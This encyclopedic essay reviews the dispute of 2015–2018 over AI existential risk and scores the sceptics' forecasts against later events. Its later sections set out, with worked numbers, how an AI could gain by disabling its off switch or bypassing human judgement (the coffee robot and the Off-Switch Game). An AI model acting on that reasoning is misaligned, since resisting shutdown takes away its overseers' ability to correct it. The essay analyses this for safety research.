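# Machine learning researchers' dismissal of AI existential risk, 2015 to 2018

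## What was being dismissed, and by whom

Between 2015 and 2018, several well-known figures in artificial intelligence (AI) told the public that fears of superintelligent machines were misplaced. The most prominent researchers among them were Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, agreed with them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued against them. The two sides disagreed about whether AI could one day threaten human survival and whether anyone should work on that possibility yet.

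Superintelligence is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring only that a machine can handle the whole range of tasks people can. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system's objective is the goal or score that developers build or train it to maximise, and most of the worry about superintelligence is about what its objective would be.

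### The argument for risk

The argument has three steps. People may one day build machines more capable than themselves. They may give those machines a misspecified objective, one that leaves out or misstates something people care about. The results may be irreversible, because people may be unable to correct a machine that out-thinks them. Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) locates the danger in deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives".

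Russell put the second step in mathematical terms in 2014. In his formulation, n quantities describe the state of the world, and the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. A system that maximises the objective will often push the remaining n − k quantities to extreme values, since doing so does not lower its score and may raise it slightly. If breathable air is among the omitted quantities, a disastrous outcome can still score highly. A weak optimiser cannot move those quantities far, so the problem grows with capability. The argument also relies on instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve another goal (staying switched on to finish a task, for instance). It relies too on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

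None of the steps specifies a date. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the safety of advanced AI, argued for starting early because the necessary research and coordination would probably take several decades. Both he and Bostrom expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did. Muehlhauser also granted that the argument does not by itself establish a serious threat, since the technical problems might prove easier than they looked, or governments might act together in time, as they had on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A sceptic can resist the conclusion by showing that one step is very unlikely, without contesting the others.

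The second and third steps are much older than Bostrom's book. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), published them in *Science* in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* drew on checkers programs that reviewed their past games and adjusted the weight they gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener inferred that programmers lose their grasp of how a learning machine reaches its conclusions, and that because people are slower than machines, they may not understand a mistake until the machine has finished making it. A bottle factory programmed to maximize output could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before the owner learned to stop it. A machine trained on war games with the wrong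 rules for victory could win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation" of it.

Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of thought for a long time, but he held that their speed alone could put them beyond human control. His warning therefore applies even if superintelligence is far off, although a fast but narrow machine threatens human survival only in special cases, such as when it controls nuclear weapons.

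Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these worries with the first step and treated the whole as an existential risk. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had pointed to such dangers before. Dafoe and Russell attribute the book's impact to its clear explanation of why superintelligent AI could have arbitrarily bad consequences and why work on the problem should begin well in advance. Bostrom explicitly declined to say that a breakthrough was near. He did not oppose the technology, and predicted that if people succeeded in controlling it, the result would be "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

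### How the argument became headline news

Two famous outsiders to the field brought the idea of AI existential risk to a mass audience. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, answered a question at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by guessing that humanity's "biggest existential threat" was AI, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Another of his remarks there supplied the headline for Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking, answering a question about an upgrade to the technology he used to communicate, said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* led with that remark.

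The worry described in the press soon came to differ from Bostrom's. When AI researchers issued an open letter on safety in January 2015, Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind. A month later, in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, a reporter asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years.

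A machine with a misspecified objective can do harm without malice or consciousness. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell said the real problem was machines that become very good at achieving something other than what people want, and called the idea of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly". Muehlhauser, speaking for Bostrom's position as well as his own, said human extinction could be a side effect of a machine using all available resources to pursue its goals.

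The sceptics mostly responded to the version of the argument in the press. Ng told the reporter that he saw no path for today's software "to turn evil". Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". Neither remark addresses the second step of the argument, though Musk's demon metaphor had invited such replies. Part of Brooks's essay does address the argument. Brooks wrote that deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, gave a machine no overarching goals and no understanding of people, and that a machine would need both to outwit humans. In 2014 that was a substantial objection to the first step, at least in the near term.

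### The people on each side

Ng was Baidu's chief scientist and had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google. LeCun headed Facebook's AI laboratory, and Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007 and was chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics, a robot maker he had founded. Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale, sided with Musk, Bostrom and Russell, and wrote the 2016 reply to Etzioni with Russell.

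Of the five leading sceptics, only Ng and LeCun specialised in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Etzioni was an AI researcher with broader interests, Brooks a roboticist and Zuckerberg an executive. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued a sceptical case from outside machine learning. The other camp was just as mixed. The sceptics sometimes presented the dispute as one between people who build AI and people who do not. That description roughly fits Musk and Hawking, but not Russell or Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who, as Splinter noted, had made an AI ethics board a condition of its sale to Google.

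### Five claims under one heading

"Dismissal" covered several claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The most sweeping objection was that superintelligence is impossible, or that the idea makes no sense. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If he were right, the argument for risk would fail at its first step. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters.

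Ng and Brooks made the more modest claim that superintelligence is too distant to work on. Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Brooks thought superintelligence was centuries away. Their claim is consistent with all three steps and disputes only what people should do now.

Others held that a superintelligent machine would be easy to keep safe. In his *Scientific American* article, Russell mentions researchers who proposed simply switching it off or having humans and machines work in teams. LeCun argued that machines would lack the human drive to dominate, which implies that they would be safe by default. Of all the replies, these address the second and third steps most directly.

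Etzioni claimed that experts are not worried, and he supported this with a survey of AI researchers. Even a perfect survey would measure their opinions, which are evidence about whether AI is dangerous only as far as their judgement is reliable.

The last claim is that talking about the risk does harm. Lanier, in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, argued that a mythology of AI as a new kind of creature distracts from practical dangers such as cheap killer drones, which are equally deadly whether a terrorist or a program directs them. MIRI (2014) noted that the *Edge* discussion was partly a response to Bostrom's book and to the remarks of Musk and Hawking. McMillan (2015), in *AI Won’t End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*, reported that Ng called the subject "a distraction" from serious issues, including the loss of jobs. Zuckerberg called doomsday talk irresponsible. A warning can do harm and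 still be true, so this claim counts against the risk itself only when combined with one of the others.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Roughly 70 people attended, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the organisers admitted no press. Most of the sessions listed in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) were on jobs, law and ethics, and the prospects for human-level AI. Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on the possibility that machines might improve themselves at a runaway pace. Russell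 also attended. None of the five leading sceptics appears in the participants' biographies, published as the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed on 11 January. It calls for research to ensure that AI systems do "what we want them to do". It mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, though an accompanying research document has a section on the latter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to both texts, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm alarm in the press and raise nearer-term problems, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

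LeCun and Etzioni both signed in support of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it, and the magazine listed the earliest in order of signing. LeCun was eleventh and Etzioni fifteenth, ahead of Musk, Bostrom and Hawking. The Institute's list of prominent signatories does not include Ng, Brooks or Zuckerberg, though they could still be among the more than 8,000 people who signed.

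Two of the five publicly backed safety research while rejecting the existential worry. These positions are consistent, because a person can want AI systems to do what their users intend without believing that failure would endanger the species. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many researchers feared extinction. Musk plainly feared it. Within days of the letter he pledged $10 million for safety research through the Institute, warning that civilisation might not recover from some outcomes, and Popular Science appended a note that it had underplayed the Institute's interest in superintelligence.

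### Sequence of the main statements

- May 1960: Wiener's paper in *Science*.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- 24 October 2014: Musk's remarks at MIT.
- November 2014: Brooks's essay on "malevolent AI".
- 2 December 2014: Hawking's BBC interview.
- January 2015: the Puerto Rico meeting (2–5 January) and the open letter (11 January).
- 2015: Brooks's *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), a second essay against fears of runaway AI.
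- February 2015: Ng's Mars remark. He repeated it on 9 March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported, and in March 2017, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).
- June 2016: Russell's article in *Scientific American*.
- September 2016: Etzioni's survey article in *MIT Technology Review*.
- November 2016: Dafoe and Russell's reply, with a response from Etzioni.
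- July 2017: the public exchange between Zuckerberg and Musk.

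## The claim that superintelligence is too far off to work on

Ng's comparison with Mars is the best-known version of this claim. He gave its fullest early form in a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, which Splinter now hosts. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil "for the same reason" that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Ng used the comparison again in March 2016 and in March 2017, when Lynch (2017) reported it for Stanford's business school. Higginbotham recorded him adding in 2016 that he did not object to others starting committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

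Ng argued that no known path leads from current systems to the danger, that the danger may be centuries away, and that nobody can work productively on a problem that distant. Most of his evidence was for the first claim. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He offered no separate evidence that the danger may be centuries away, and said "I don't know" when he gave that estimate.

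The premise about productive work matters most, because a distant problem can still deserve some early effort if that effort helps, and useless effort is a waste even when the danger is close. Ng's word "evil" doesn't affect the argument, since the same reasoning about timing applies to a machine with a misspecified objective.

### How long preparation takes

Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum in October 2019 that the right time to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to develop a defence.

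Suppose a danger is 40 years off and preparing for it takes 30 years. Work can wait 10 years, but work that begins in year 15 finishes five years late. If the danger is 300 years off, work can wait 270 years and Russell's reply has no force. The reply therefore depends on some chance that the danger arrives much sooner than Ng expected, though that chance need not be large. If there is a one-in-ten chance of arrival within 40 years, anyone who waits more than 10 years accepts at least a one-in-ten chance of being unprepared. Russell himself wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that there were probably decades in which to plan.

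Russell also thought the Mars analogy was false. It appeals to the intuition that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. In his view, a closer analogy was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived.

The asteroid analogy also has a weakness, because astronomers would know the asteroid's orbit and engineers could test ways of deflecting it. Ng complained that AI researchers had nothing comparable to work on, since nobody knew what the dangerous machine would look like. This was a serious point in 2015, because a safety method for one kind of system may be useless for its successor.

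Suppose, in the example, that the machine's design becomes clear only 10 years before the danger arrives, and that a year of work before then is worth some fraction of a year of work afterwards. People who start now get 30 early years and 10 late ones. If the early years are worth nothing, they get only 10 of the 30 useful years they need, and starting earlier would not help. If each early year is worth half a late one, they get 25 useful years, which is five short but much better than 10. If each is worth two-thirds, they finish just in time.

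In its strongest form, Ng's premise implies that early work is futile. But concluding that people can safely wait also requires assuming that preparation will be quick once they know the design (ten years or less in this example). Ng did not defend that assumption in the interview.

Some early work may also carry over from one design to another. In 2016 Russell gave the example of a machine that is uncertain what people value and learns about it by watching their choices. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, and the reasoning does not depend on a particular algorithm. Russell conceded that the field was in its infancy. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a rebuttal of a later article by Etzioni, argued for starting early because researchers might learn which routes to AGI are easiest to make safe, which is useful only well before anyone has followed one to the end.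 Both examples count against the view that there was nothing to do, though neither shows that early work would be enough.

### Brooks on timing and evidence

In a September essay, Brooks (2017) listed seven habits of thought that lead to bad predictions about AI, six of which concern timing and evidence. He thought AGI was "of course" possible in principle, but much further away than many commentators believed.

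The essay begins with Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Its example is GPS. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to guide bombs, first used them for this in combat in 1991, and nearly cancelled the programme several times. Today GPS helps to synchronise the electrical grid. Brooks thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, but were probably underestimating it in the long term. Russell could have accepted all of this, because a danger that arrives slowly and is then larger than expected is a good reason to prepare early.

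Brooks's second complaint was that people imagine future AI as magic. He argued that Isaac Newton, handed an iPhone, could not have guessed that it needed recharging, and that people are equally ignorant of the limits of a machine nobody knows how to build. When Brooks questioned the danger of AGI, opponents told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. He called this "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument". The criticism is fair when applied to people who answer each objection by imagining a more powerful machine. But ignorance of a machine's limits is no better a reason to be confident that it will come late.

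Two more of the errors involve inferring too much from a machine's success at a task. A person who can say that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer either question. Observers who saw the captions assumed the systems had the wider competence that a person would have. Verbs such as "learn", "read" and "understand" encourage this mistake. Marvin Minsky called them suitcase words, because each covers many different abilities, and a machine may have only a small part of them.

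Brooks used the iPod to show that exponential growth can stop. The storage that about $400 bought doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Had that continued, a $400 iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the top model held 128, because customers had stopped needing more room for music. AI progress was even less regular. Brooks described the success of deep learning as an isolated event that took thirty years of work and that nobody had predicted. That undermines forecasts of steady acceleration. It undermines forecasts of a long wait just as much, because the next such event might also be unpredicted.

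The last error Brooks described was expecting fast deployment. He had seen factories still running Windows 3.0, and he noted that the US Air Force planned to fly bombers from the early 1960s until at least 2040. Both examples involve physical equipment. Brooks also noted that Facebook released new features almost hourly, because new code costs almost nothing to deploy. A danger from software in existing data centres would therefore not depend on factories replacing their wiring.

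One reader commented that similar arguments could dismiss the threat of global warming. Brooks replied that data had long supported global warming, whereas there was "no evidence at all that super intelligence machines are possible". He added that people would be "frozen by fears" if they drew no line between science fiction and reality. He was right that nobody in 2017 had measurements pointing to superintelligence the way temperature records point to warming. But he had told another reader that he liked to think of himself as a thinking machine, and human brains are evidence that matter can think at the human level. They don't show whether anything can think much better or whether people can build it.

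### Whether superintelligence is possible at all

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report from the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), had expressed a stronger doubt. It said that a race of superhuman robots was neither "on the horizon" nor "probably even possible". Russell, who quoted the line in IEEE Spectrum, knew of no earlier case in which serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He likened it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, and Russell asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

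Russell was right on his main point, that a claim of probable impossibility needs a reason, and the report gave none. But he may have read too much into the sentence, which contrasts real AI with the movies. A "race" of robots is a narrower idea than superhuman AI. He also guessed that the motive was tribalism, a wish to defend the field against attack, but the motive doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

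Russell used an example from nuclear physics to show the danger of such claims. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction.

The story shows that a leading expert can be confident and wrong about what is possible in his own field, and that the decisive idea can come without warning. It doesn't show how often this happens. People remember Rutherford because of the striking timing, but few remember the sceptical remarks that turned out to be right. Overoptimistic forecasts are also easy to find. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Even Szilard's idea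 took nine years to lead to the first reactor, which ran in December 1942.

### The forecasts against 2026

Several of the sceptics' statements are specific enough to check. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student could after a month of a first programming class. He inferred that AI systems were a long way from writing AI systems better than people do. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Brooks described 2017 accurately, but the gap shrank very quickly. The continued need for people in most code changes still supports part of his inference.

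Similarly, models can now do far more than caption a photo, as in Brooks's Frisbee example, but his warning against inferring competence from one good performance still applies to them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

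The premise that there was no visible path is harder to score. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. He counts large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, as a success for this prediction, while admitting that he "had no idea it would be LLMs". That is generous, because LLMs are themselves a form of deep learning. The date of the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, matters more for Ng's argument. It appeared in June 2017, three months after Ng said at Stanford that there was "no clear path" and three months before Brooks wrote in an essay that nobody had any real idea how to build AGI. Neither statement reflected how close a major step towards today's systems was, so the lack of a visible path is weak evidence that superintelligence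 is far off.

The computer scientist Cal Newport denies that LLMs will lead to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he restates Ng's premise almost unchanged, arguing that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible, and that scaling up LLMs will not be nearly enough. Anyone who holds this premise now has to account for much more capable systems than in 2015. Ng's example was machine translation, which lagged far behind people despite being trained on vast amounts of text. Since then, machines have become much better at language through more text and larger networks.

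Self-driving cars are the best test of Brooks's views on deployment. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway. Brooks wrote in 2017 that real deployment could take four to six decades after that drive, putting it between 2027 and 2047. He had observed that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a first demonstration, and on 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) gave dates for many such claims and promised to review them annually until 2050. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032.

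By January 2025 Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", as Brooks acknowledged, eight years ahead of his date. He denies that this refutes him, because people still help the cars. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that the cars do depend on people, when they blocked intersections while waiting for remote staff to confirm what they should do. Brooks was much closer than the executives, whether or not remote help disqualifies a service. If it does, his range of four to six decades could still prove right. If it does not, the cars arrived slightly before the range began.

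His other predictions about the physical world have mostly held up, and when he was wrong he was often too optimistic. He thought a robot might carry a package from a van to inside a front door in 2025, but as of mid-2026 he knew of no plausible demonstration of this. The list is limited as evidence about superintelligence, however. Most entries predict that something will not happen before a given year, which is wrong only if it happens earlier, so the format favours a pessimist. The list also gives no date for superintelligence. Its closest entries are a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does, not before 2050. These are robots, but progress since 2018 has been fastest in language and code, which do not require a body.

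Etzioni proposed a different test in 2020, in the *MIT Technology Review* article *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He named four "canaries", early signs that human-level AI might be approaching:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors able to handle the whole range of a doctor's work
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with a voice assistant on a rich topic

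Amazon's Alexa had just failed to tell whether "it" referred to the trophy or the bag in a sentence about a trophy too large for a carry-on. Etzioni wrote of Ng's Mars remark, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct."

At least one of Etzioni's warning signs has since appeared, so by his own rule Ng's remark no longer holds. Chatbots passed the conversation test within about three years, and Brooks, who is not an AI enthusiast, noted that ChatGPT's performance "pushes way past the old comparisons". AI has partly met the test for driving, for the reasons above. It has also partly met the one for framing learning problems, if DeepMind's figures are a guide, since AI does much of the coding there but people still direct most of it. An AI doctor in Etzioni's full sense would need to match human doctors across many tasks and unexpected cases, which no single test can establish.

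Etzioni also supplied the assumption missing from Ng's argument. He wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that preparation might take many years and that off-switches are not an easy problem. Etzioni didn't estimate how long the work would take, so his assurance is a guess that preparation would be short. The years since AI passed the conversation test are the first chance to check that guess.

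His other argument was that planning for very unlikely catastrophes resembles Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. *Response to Oren Etzioni* answers that people buckle seat belts and insure their houses against events that are less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI. Which comparison fits depends on the probability of catastrophe. Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 800 lives, too few to justify a large research programme, whereas a chance of one in a thousand would mean an expected loss of eight million.

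Ng was still dismissing the warnings in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that they were "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. In 2015 he had allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years and argued only that it was too early to work on the problem. The comparison with Mars concerns timing, so it does not support his more recent claims about how likely extinction is and why people warn of it.

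## The claim that machines would have no reason to harm people

Ng's comparison with Mars did not address whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous once it existed. LeCun argued that it would be harmless unless people deliberately made it dangerous. In the BBC's *Intelligent Machines* interview of September 2015, he said that people do bad things to each other because of drives such as self-preservation, the need for food and the desire to reproduce. He saw "absolutely no reason" to build robots with the same drives.

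LeCun was more precise that month in an email interview for Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He expected some machines to have emotions, which he described as the effect of basic drives and the anticipation of rewards. But he said designers would choose the drives, and could include altruism and leave out jealousy and self-preservation. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador added that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate, whereas AI never needed to evolve.

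The argument is right about where human drives come from and who designs machines, but its conclusion also depends on the assumption that a machine would protect itself or seek power only if it had an instinct to do so.

LeCun's second argument was about engineering. In a February 2016 Facebook post, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he wrote that a robot takeover "would require a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. If a catastrophe needed five independent mistakes, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. But mistakes in one project often share a cause, such as a rush to release a product, and then the chance of all five is much higher.

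The same post proposed building a narrow AI whose only purpose would be to destroy a malevolent AGI. LeCun put the whole post between tags marking it as not really serious. Muehlhauser assumed the tags applied only to this proposal and answered the rest. His main point was again that the worry was about harmful side effects, not malevolence.

In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* (2017), an interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if a hedge fund programmed a machine to maximise returns, and the best way to do so was to buy up food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society has "a lot of checks and balances". He said that most companies simply maximise profits, and laws keep the economy from going haywire. He added that making AI reliable would take time, as it had with aeroplanes. On this view, safety depends on institutions stopping a program that might attempt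 something terrible, not on the program lacking bad drives. Institutions can do that only if they notice in time and remain more powerful than the program.

### The coffee robot

The hedge-fund program is an example of the problem that Russell (2014) had described in *Of myths and moonshine* in terms of omitted variables. Here the omitted variable is how many people have enough to eat. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

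His example of self-preservation was a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee when it is off. In Scientific American he called self-preservation "a logical consequence" of having a purpose, so neither nature nor a designer needs to add it.

Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, failing is worth 0, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone switches the robot off first. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.8. If disabling the switch guarantees success but takes time and effort equivalent to a loss of 0.01, disabling it is worth 0.99. The robot does better by disabling the switch, although its objective does not mention survival.

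The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever the loss from doing so is less than the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of success, a product of 0.2 in this example. If the chance of a shutdown were only 0.005, the robot would leave the switch alone, because doing so would be worth 0.995. A weak robot would also have trouble reaching the switch, or would risk punishment for trying. These obstacles shrink as a machine becomes more capable, so it may leave its switch alone for years and then have reason to disable it once it can do so easily. Russell thought this was why people could not rely on switching off a superintelligent machine. In IEEE Spectrum he compared relying on the switch to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

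LeCun's first argument fails as he stated it in 2015, because self-preserving behaviour doesn't require a self-preservation instinct. This doesn't refute his second argument, since a competent designer might give the robot a better objective.

### Brooks on machines that understand people

In a September 2017 essay, Brooks granted that misaligned objectives cause small problems. After he bought an airline ticket, for example, web pages showed him advertisements for tickets to the same city. But he argued that a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips could not exist, because no program could be clever enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people.

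Brooks was answering a passage from Russell's essay "Will They Make Us Better People?", though he chose not to name Russell. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* excerpted the essay, along with many others, in 2015.

Russell answered Brooks by name in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that understanding a harm is different from caring about it. A machine may know that it is causing problems for people, but if its objective gives those problems no weight, they are "none of its concern", and its knowledge of people only helps it predict what they will do.

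This is an application of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom drew from the philosopher David Hume. A machine's intelligence determines how well it predicts the world and finds ways to reach a goal, but neither ability supplies the goal. Russell's example was that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher whose essay appeared in the same collection as Russell's, asked readers to imagine a mind that prefers a flourishing civilisation to a universe of paper clips. Somewhere in its workings, a comparison ranks the first above the second. Reversing that comparison gives a mind with the same beliefs about the world but the opposite preference.

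The thesis is only that such combinations are possible. Brooks's objection can be restated as a claim about how often engineers would produce a brilliant machine with a terrible goal, which the thesis does not estimate. Engineers who could build a machine with a deep understanding of people would also have better ways to specify what people want. That is a reason for some optimism, provided they use them before the machine is powerful enough to do harm.

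Brooks also thought Russell's hope of proving machines safe was futile. He argued that large teams working for years cannot prove that hackers will never break into a 1,000-line program, so nobody will prove much about a large AI system. He pointed out that people have lived and worked with horses for thousands of years, even though horses are autonomous, have desires of their own and are far stronger than people, and "we had not a single theorem about horses".

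His point about proof is strong, because any proof about how a machine will behave in the world rests on assumptions about the world that may be false. The example of horses is weaker evidence, because people control horses by out-thinking them, and a superintelligent machine would have that advantage over people. In Scientific American, Russell used gorillas as the comparison, which would probably regret it if they had accidentally created humans.

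Brooks's last argument was that superintelligence would not arrive suddenly in an otherwise unchanged world. Less capable and merely annoying machines would come first, and people would adjust both the machines and their own surroundings in response. People made most technologies safe this way, and it should work for any fault that appears while a machine is still weak. The coffee robot shows how it could fail, because years of good behaviour by robots that cannot reach their off switches are little evidence of how a robot that can reach its switch would behave.

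### Making the machine uncertain

As a remedy, Russell proposed a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values but which is uncertain what they are. In Scientific American he explained that such a machine would keep its off switch working because a person who reaches for the switch gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something wrong.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. The paper, which Russell co-wrote, cited LeCun's email interview among the informal arguments it set out to examine. In the model, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

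Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +1 to the human and 0.2 to it being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the robot waits, a human who knows which case holds will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

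This result depends on the human judging correctly. If the human in this example chooses wrongly a third of the time, waiting is worth 0.4, the same as acting at once. Above that error rate, the robot does better by bypassing the human. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it has learned enough to put the chance of the bad outcome at 0.01, bypassing is better once the human errs about 2% of the time. The paper's own example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

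Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also noted that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation, because a person who lacks some of the robot's evidence may stop a good action.

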